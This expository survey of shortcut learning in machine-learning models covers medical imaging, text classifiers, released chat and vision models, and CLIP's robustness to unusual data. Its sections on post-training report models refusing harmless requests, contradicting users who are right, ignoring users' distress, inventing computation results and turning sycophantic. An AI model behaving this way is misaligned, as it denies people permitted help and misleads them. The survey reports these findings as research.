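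Formatting mattered most, but no single feature explained the whole result. The cause was easier to see in other datasets. The tool that extracted DCLM-Baseline's text often put blank lines between sentences, and FineWeb-Edu consists mainly of educational and scientific pages because its makers selected for them.

These fingerprints also appear in text written by models trained on the datasets. Mansour and Heckel took three released models, each trained on only one of the datasets, and generated passages from a single starting word or word piece. A classifier trained on the original datasets identified the right source for 89.2% of the passages, close to its 89.8% on the original texts. A developer's choice of filter therefore affects what the model writes, though this is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because training rewards a language model for imitating its data. Training on one dataset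 also left small models worse at predicting text from the others.

Two sources can differ even when a classifier fails to tell them apart. Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could not distinguish GPT-4o's answers to one set of prompts from DeepSeek-V3's, with an error rate of 48.7%. A larger classifier reduced the error rate to 30%.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Features that identify a collection become a shortcut when the label also depends on the collection. This happens easily in medicine, because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and an Indiana network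 3,807. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH data alone did worse on the other source than on their own. Their performance on the Indiana data, however, was not significantly different from their performance on their own source.

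Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. Heat maps of the regions with the most influence on its predictions highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal marker. The images therefore contain information about the hospital system, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. Varying the pneumonia rates in the pooled training data gave stronger evidence of that, because only networks trained with unequal rates did significantly worse in Indiana.

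Many COVID-19 research teams made the problem worse in 2020 by taking X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so an image's source almost determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained networks on data of this kind. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from elsewhere. Heat maps and altered images suggested that the networks relied partly on text markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that good results at a new hospital do not rule out shortcuts, because its images may contain the same ones.

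Recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues found several patterns of shortcut use in networks trained on public sets of chest X-rays, tissue slides and photographs of skin lesions. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) describe models that often fail when moved to another hospital or make of scanner. Neither paper tested commercial products, so they do not show how often systems in clinical use have this problem.

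### Tools that look for shortcuts in images

The search for shortcuts in image models usually starts with heat maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (2019) groups the heat maps of a whole dataset by similarity, and a person then checks the groups for "Clever Hans" behaviour, where a model gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue. This can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, but only if the person recognises them.

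Achara and colleagues automated more of the comparison. Besides the network under examination, they train one to predict an attribute that might serve as a shortcut, such as a patient's sex, and another to do the original task on data balanced for that attribute. For each image, they divide the heat map of each network into a grid and rank the squares by importance. Let u be the ranking for the examined network, v the one for the attribute network and w the one for the balanced network. The shortcut score is then

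ρ = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. Subtracting them removes the parts of both rankings that the balanced network explains. A high score means that the examined network looks where the attribute network looks, beyond what the task seems to require.

They then grouped images with similar patterns, because an average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In their tests, certain groups contained a large share of the network's errors. To check whether the regions mattered to the network's decisions, they weakened its internal features from shortcut regions and strengthened those from task regions. This generally reduced performance differences between groups of images.

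The method needs a known attribute, so it can only locate shortcuts that researchers already suspect. Heat maps also show only where the evidence a network uses is located, not what it is. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) warns that information outside the visible content of an image can deceive even experienced researchers. For example, camera and compression traces are spread over the whole image, including the parts that show the object.

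### Testing whether a text classifier uses a clue

For text, researchers can remove a suspected clue and see whether the answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole search, in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data.
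3. The classifier labels counterexamples to each pattern. If it doesn't give them the pattern's usual label unusually often, the pattern drops out.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the classifier uses the pattern.

On MultiNLI, the search yielded ten patterns, including the known clues of negation, shared words and length. BERT, an older pretrained language model, used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Both models had trained on the same examples, so no one could have predicted the difference from the dataset's statistics. Models also did not always use patterns that correlated strongly with a label. When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were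 ten times as high as otherwise, but neither model relied on this pattern.

According to the test, BERT used none of the 13 checkable word patterns in two sets of film reviews, although these patterns predicted sentiment well. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like these express the sentiment that the task is about. BERT may still use such words, though. An edit that removes a favourable word must keep the review favourable, so something else in the review must still be favourable, and BERT can rely on that instead.

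Human annotators had marked eight demographic groups in a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Without access to their annotations, the search found patterns for six of the groups, all except "male" and "female". The first two steps of the search also work without a classifier. In a set of paired chatbot answers, one preferred and one rejected, they identified length, formatting and apologetic refusals as signs of whether an answer was preferred. This shows only that these features are present in the data.

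The method can find only patterns that someone can write as a short rule, which excludes most differences of topic or style. Of 100 edits checked, only 94 preserved the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, the editor removed them together, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large.

### A change that leaves the right answer alone

Some tasks allow a cleaner test, because theory guarantees that a certain change does not affect the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (November 2026) used such a test to study models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms search for a function's lowest value and use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching or squeezing the scale of values without changing their order has no effect on them. The researchers confirmed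 that the algorithms' relative performance was identical on all 240 test problems after such a change.

The prediction model received 59 measurements of each problem, 23 of which depended on the scale. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average, was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the rescaled ones. A model that received only the other 36 measurements scored 0.45 on both. The full model also had those 36, but it had learned to rely on the 23 scale-dependent measurements, which the algorithms don't use.

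Doubling the training set with more problems of the same kind did not help, as R² on the rescaled problems stayed at or below 0.27. Computing the measurements from ranks instead of values removed the shortcut, and R² was then 0.66 on both sets. The direct evidence comes from one pair of algorithms on one benchmark, and the comparison with the 36-measurement model became inconclusive once the researchers accounted for chance in which problem types the benchmark included.

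Researchers can rarely run such a test on medical images, because they cannot change which scanner took an X-ray and be certain that the signs of pneumonia stay the same.

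## Tests of released general-purpose models

Companies train general-purpose models on text and pictures from much of the public internet. This variety might break many spurious correlations, such as the one between cows and grass, because a collection that large includes many pictures of cows on beaches. But most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't count how often a feature goes with an answer. They can still test whether a model uses a feature by changing it in the prompt, but they can't tell from such a test where the model learned to rely on it. To find out, researchers study the few models whose training data is public.

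### A search for misplaced behaviour

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that models learn in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. These datasets rarely show when not to use the behaviour, so a model may learn to associate it with incidental features of the prompts.

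For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. It could evidently do the sum, but something in the question led it to contradict itself. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never did so for "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error, so the spurious feature remains unknown.

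To find such failures automatically, they built a search tool called SURF. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on models whose data and inner workings are secret:

1. The researchers describe a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. They also supply a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian".
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and the model under test answers them.
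3. A judge, also a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
4. The tool keeps the prompts with the highest scores. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it, and the next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of the final 75 prompts that produced the failure:

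| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a user who is right | Ignoring distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
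| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

The table shows failure rates on 75 of the highest-scoring prompts, not in ordinary use. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, which at ten rounds each would try 54,000 prompts. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that, among its many attempts, the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. A low figure is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed failures. The search used attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made it better at finding failures in Tülu 3 than in other models.

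The failures were repeatable. In nine experiments, Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Failures became much rarer when the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a user's message. People who use Claude with these instructions should therefore see fewer such failures than the researchers did in their search.

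### Tracing failures to open training data

Tülu 3 is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) post-trained on data it then published. The first stage used about 940,000 example prompts and responses. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to trace a bad answer back to these examples. A language model first lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. TURF then identifies what was wrong with the bad answer, such as code that nobody requested, and finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It counts how often each attribute of the prompt that produced the bad answer appears in the prompts paired with those responses, and the most frequent attribute is the suspected trigger.

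Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code, even when the questions had nothing to do with programming. TURF identified formal, elaborate vocabulary as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset.

Even a few examples can have a similar effect. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training prompts taught it that Ai2 had made it, but it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. Presumably, few other examples covered who made AI models, so little in the data contradicted the simpler rule that Ai2 makes them all.

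TURF does not adjust its counts for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset, so an attribute shared by most prompts could get a high count without being the trigger. Gururangan and colleagues' word scores avoided this problem by comparing each count with the number expected by chance. With TURF, an experiment is needed to confirm that an attribute with a high count is the trigger.

Murray and colleagues tested how Tülu 3 responds to LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. LaTeX appears in 23% of the prompts in one of the model's mathematics datasets, compared with 0.07% in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it makes up the results. The researchers added LaTeX to questions from another source without changing their content. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50% more often,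 and its accuracy fell because the made-up results were often wrong. A later stage of training, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, had not removed this behavior.

They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for answers such as "YES" or "No". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, changed only slightly, so the new layout probably did not make the questions themselves much harder.

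The strongest evidence comes from retraining models on altered data. One of Tülu 3's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts that teach it to challenge false assumptions, and about 250 of these concern inventions. For example, one prompt asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response denies that he did. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true claims of the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The intended solution was to check whether the claim was true, but rejecting every question of this form fits the 250 examples equally well.

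Murray and colleagues trained models with varying numbers of these rejections and of added examples that accepted true claims. Removing rejections or adding acceptances reduced the wrongful denials. Leaving out the whole dataset of challenges also reduced them, which suggests that its other examples had made the models more inclined to contradict users in general. In all cases, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as intended.

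Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with the harmless phrase "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 of its training examples have prompts with two numbered parts, and 93% of the responses to those prompts end with the phrase. In another retraining experiment, models trained on the same responses without the phrase never used it, which ruled out Llama's earlier training as the source.

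The retraining covered only the first stage of post-training. Comparisons of Tülu 3's published versions show that later stages strengthened some of the learned associations and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. All three model sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) learned from the same examples and showed the measured associations, the smallest most consistently.

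Training on other open datasets has also had unintended effects. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on Dolci, the data behind the OLMo models, learned to be sycophantic, or too eager to please, when answering questions about physics. Dolci includes about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. According to Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, training on these pairs improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with some harmful requests. This is not necessarily shortcut learning, since a model can become more compliant without relying on any particular spurious feature.

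### Questions about misleading pictures

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for spurious correlations in models that answer questions about pictures. They could not examine the training data, so they started from the mistakes of one strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and narrowed them down:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks | 55,911 |
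| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, shown the error, attributed it to a spurious feature | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| A test with generated pictures supported the explanation | 124 |

In the last step, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it for each question. The correct answer was the same for all twenty. For instance, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine may lead a model to answer that it is raining, so ten pictures would show sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten would show sunny scenes without one. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

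With only ten pictures in each set, some questions could pass this test by luck. If a feature has no effect and a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each picture, the model would still show a 30-point drop about 13% of the time. At least one of three independent models would do so about 35% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the result as a whole, because 64% of the questions passed, but some of the 124 correlations may not be real. Others are correlations only in a loose sense. For example, a model that mistakes a mannequin for a living person may just be failing to see the difference.

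The researchers then tested 15 models on the 124 original pictures, the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
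| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| *Random guessing* | *40.7%* | *40.7%* | *40.7%* |

Across all 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.3% to 37.9% on the original pictures, from 23.4% to 51.5% on the generated ones and from 64.0% to 85.5% on ordinary questions. Random guessing would score about 41% on the original pictures, and every model did worse than that. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain this. Something in the pictures seems to have led the models towards particular wrong answers.

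The scores are also low partly because of how the questions were chosen. GPT-4o had already answered all 124 wrongly, so it would have scored zero if it had repeated its answers. Other models probably share many of its mistakes, but a test built from another model's errors might have ranked the models differently. GPT-4o was one of the best models on the generated pictures.

The gap between misleading and ordinary questions also does not measure the effect of the spurious features, although Yang and colleagues interpret it that way. The ordinary questions may just be easier. Generated pictures of the same scenes without the feature would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers used those only to select the 124 questions.

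### Fine-tuning on misleading pictures

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to resist misleading features in general. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, on about 70% of the correlations and tested them on others that they had held back. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original pictures for those unseen correlations, followed by its accuracy on ordinary questions:

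| Examples used for fine-tuning | Llama: misleading / ordinary | Qwen: misleading / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 73.4% | 35.2% / 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% / 71.2% | 34.4% / 79.8% |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2% / 66.5% | 45.6% / 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% / 56.8% | 78.4% / 67.2% |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% / 64.7% | 64.8% / 74.5% |

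Fine-tuning on generated misleading pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations but lowered it on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data recovered about half of the loss. The generated set was ten times as large as the original, so part of its advantage may come from its size. In a separate trial, the researchers kept the size fixed and varied only the share of misleading pictures. As the share rose, accuracy again improved on unseen correlations and fell on ordinary questions.

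Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had relied on shortcuts to answer them. But the models may have learned a new shortcut. In every misleading picture, the most tempting answer is wrong, so a model can do well by rejecting whatever answer the most prominent object suggests. That rule would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where an umbrella usually does mean rain. The results fit both explanations. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish them.

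A warning in the prompt took less work but was less effective. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of random guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

### Results for newer models

All the models in the SpuriVerse test have been superseded. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four later models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, by giving them questions about pictures without the pictures. The models described images they had never received and based their reasoning on them. On every benchmark, they reached more than half of their usual accuracy. Like the results from SNLI classifiers given only the hypothesis, this shows that the questions contain clues to their answers, although some of the correct answers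 were lucky guesses. It does not show that the models ignore a picture when they have one.

Changing one suspected cue gives more direct evidence. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven openly available models, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way on both trips. Needing the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but distance still affected the car wash answers, where it should have been irrelevant. Six models recommended walking to the car wash at short distances. The seventh correctly chose driving,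 but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A correct answer can therefore come from the wrong rule. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp", where the change reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 took the necessary precaution in every scenario with a hidden obstacle, so it would have had a perfect score on those alone, but it also took the precaution in 18% of the scenarios without one. The corresponding rates were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters.

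Distance is usually a good guide to whether to walk, so models could easily have learned to rely on it from ordinary text, but nobody has traced the error to particular training data. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models tasks that were impossible for an unstated reason and full of distracting numbers. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. The researchers had built the test from questions that made a model fail. Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main cause, because models that noticed the problem but went along with the task could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading context.

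Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, most of them newer, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four that set the same kind of task with different details. Each model answered every question six times. The score for a family is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions at once:

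family score = the product, over the four questions, of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers to a question, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, its accuracy is 95.8%, but its family score is only 5/15, or 33%. The five best models in the exam answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, while their family scores averaged 85.8%.

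Relying on superficial details would lower a model's family score, but so would occasional slips for any other reason. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and classed 73% as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. In another 8%, the model under test had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or had accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle although a key condition had changed. These errors look most like shortcuts, and they make up about 0.8% of all answers in the exam. That figure depends on how many questions altered a familiar problem or contained a false premise, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes these errors on such questions.

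Shortcuts could also cause some perception errors, for instance if a model reports an object's usual colour rather than its colour in the picture. The exam cannot show whether they do, because its variants do not isolate one suspected feature at a time. It also cannot show how often such errors occur in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one error in a panel of earlier models. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Models from three companies may share a misleading association, or the picture may just be hard to read. Telling these explanations apart would require more versions of the picture, each changing a single detail.

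## Comparisons of training sets of different size and origin

When a model turns out to rely on a shortcut, a common suggestion is to collect more data. That could mean more examples from the same source, examples from a new source, or more counterexamples. In the cow and camel dataset, these have different effects:

| Training set | Photographs | Counterexamples | Accuracy of the background rule |
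|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Ten times as many from the same source | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| Original plus 1,000 with random backgrounds | 2,000 | 550 | 72.5% |
| Original plus 900 counterexamples | 1,900 | 950 | 50% |

Making the dataset ten times larger leaves the correlation unchanged, but the 500 counterexamples can still help because they show more individual cows on sand, in more poses and kinds of light. With that many counterexamples, the makers could also build a balanced dataset as large as the original by keeping 250 photographs from each group.

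A new source lowers the correlation only if its photographers had different habits. It can also introduce a new spurious feature. If the second source contained mostly camels, for example, any trace its cameras left in the images would help predict the label.

### Effective robustness

Real training sets are harder to compare, because a larger one usually makes a model better at everything. Higher accuracy on unusual pictures may then reflect higher accuracy in general. *Effective robustness*, a measure from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), corrects for this. Researchers take a set of ordinary models, usually trained on ImageNet, and plot their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. The points fall close to a straight line if both axes use the logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. The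 line predicts how well an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy x will do out of distribution:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. A model's effective robustness is its actual out-of-distribution accuracy minus β(x).

For example, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a network on about 193 million pictures, nearly all from the web. It scored 68.34% on the ordinary ImageNet test. The line predicts that an ImageNet model with this score would recognise about 14% of the black-and-white drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The network recognised 44.78%, so its effective robustness was about 31 percentage points.

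A model with an effective robustness of zero is only as robust as the ordinary models used to fit the line, so it may still rely on shortcuts. A positive value does not show which shortcut a model avoids, because a test set can remove several cues at once. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, removes colour, texture and most backgrounds.

### The dispute over CLIP

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their captions. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together than those for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a cow" and selects the closest.

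CLIP was far more robust than earlier models. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that researchers collected by nearly the same procedure as the original. CLIP models lost about 6. When OpenAI compared CLIP with an ImageNet network that was equally accurate on the ordinary test, CLIP kept much more of its accuracy as the pictures became less like ImageNet. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cautions that OpenAI kept the training data secret, so outsiders could not check how much of it resembled the test pictures.

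In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five differences between CLIP and earlier models as possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, their origin, training with captions, the wording of the sentences used for classification, and the loss function. Earlier experiments had already made the number of pictures an unlikely cause, because models trained on random parts of a dataset are less accurate than models trained on all of it but stay on the same line. This comparison is the closest real counterpart to multiplying the cow and camel dataset by ten.

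To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on the pictures with this text, as CLIP is trained, and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both kinds of network followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP.

The next experiment used different pictures. One network trained on about 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then on the 1.7 million whose captions named a single ImageNet category, with that category as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the out-of-distribution tests. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million pictures with captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than ImageNet models. Changing the wording of the sentences or using similar loss functions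 on ImageNet did not produce the gain.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP owed its robustness to a more diverse set of training pictures. Their experiments support the claim that the pictures were responsible better than the claim that diversity was, because they did not vary diversity separately. The scores also show that a model can have high effective robustness and still misclassify four out of five unusual pictures. Size therefore still matters, because a larger training set raises a model's accuracy even if its effective robustness stays the same.

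*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models on pictures from six web sources and found that no source was best on every test. Pictures from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

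Nguyen and colleagues then mixed 7.5 million pictures from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION. The line for models trained on this mixture lay between the lines for models trained on 15 million pictures from either source alone. Using all 30 million pictures gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture, so the added pictures did not make up for the weaker source. They describe this as diluting the robustness of the best source. But the best source differed from test to test, so a developer who cannot predict the conditions of use may still prefer a mixture. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) likewise found that no training source always produced more robust models across changes in factors such as shape and pattern.

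Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned the way effective robustness is measured. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on Flickr pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the out-of-distribution test. The Flickr models looked more robust when the in-distribution accuracy came from the ordinary ImageNet test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it came from a test of Flickr pictures. A model tends to score lower on a test from an unfamiliar source, which lowers its predicted out-of-distribution accuracy and makes its actual out-of-distribution accuracy look high by comparison.

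Shi and colleagues therefore predicted out-of-distribution accuracy from both tests together, fitting a plane instead of a line. The predictions became more accurate, and the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. Some of the gain reported in 2021 may have come from evaluating CLIP with a test that favored the models it was compared with.

CLIP might also have done well because it had seen the test pictures, or very similar ones, in training. In a public collection of 400 million web pictures, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They removed 8.3 million web pictures that were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, the score in the worked example above, so close matches explained only a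 small part of the gain. They had added ImageNet's training pictures to the web data, which lessens the problem that Shi and colleagues describe.

The remaining web pictures still included many other drawings, though, and a drawing of a cat may help a network recognise a drawing of a dog. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. It identified at least 6.4% of the earlier, pruned dataset, or about 12 million pictures, as renditions. When they then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifier had confidently identified as natural images, CLIP did much worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale data gives only an "illusion" of generalising to new conditions.

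The larger collection did help the model recognise drawings, but it helped by including drawings, much as photographs of cows on sand would help with cows on a beach. That is enough for someone who only wants a model that recognises drawings. The result gives no reason to expect the same robustness under conditions that are rare on the web.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Drawings test a change of style. To test backgrounds, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal from 13,100 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For each kind, they compared a background on which one particular CLIP model did well with another on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. The table shows the results for a larger network, ViT-L/14, after training on different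 collections:

| Training set | Approximate number of pictures | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| OpenAI's data | 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| DataComp-1B | 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by less than two points. DataComp-1B is half the size of LAION-2B, but its makers filtered it more strictly, and training on it gave a much smaller drop. The filtered data also raised accuracy on the usual backgrounds, so it may have improved recognition in general rather than reduced reliance on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness. But a smaller network trained on DFN-2B scored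 85.0% and 70.6%, no better than a larger one trained on LAION-2B, which scored 85.7% and 73.1%.

ImageNet models generally had smaller drops than CLIP models, the reverse of the 2021 result. The test favours ImageNet models because Wang and colleagues selected backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed. Differences in accuracy also affect this comparison. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 81.4% and 66.1%, almost the same as a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B.

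Two papers dispute that backgrounds cause most of the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for some CLIP models, isolating the animals from their backgrounds hardly changed the drop, which stayed at about 10% for a model trained on DataComp. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used heat maps to sort a CLIP model's errors by whether the animal or the background had influenced them most. The model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with usual backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. The background was responsible for 6.2% of the errors in the first set and 7.3% in the second, or 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs. By this count, backgrounds explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two sets. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common.

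This count is probably too low, because the background can change the decision between two similar animals even when the heat map highlights the animal. But the count is still a reason not to attribute the whole drop to shortcut learning, since an animal in a tree may also be farther away or partly hidden.

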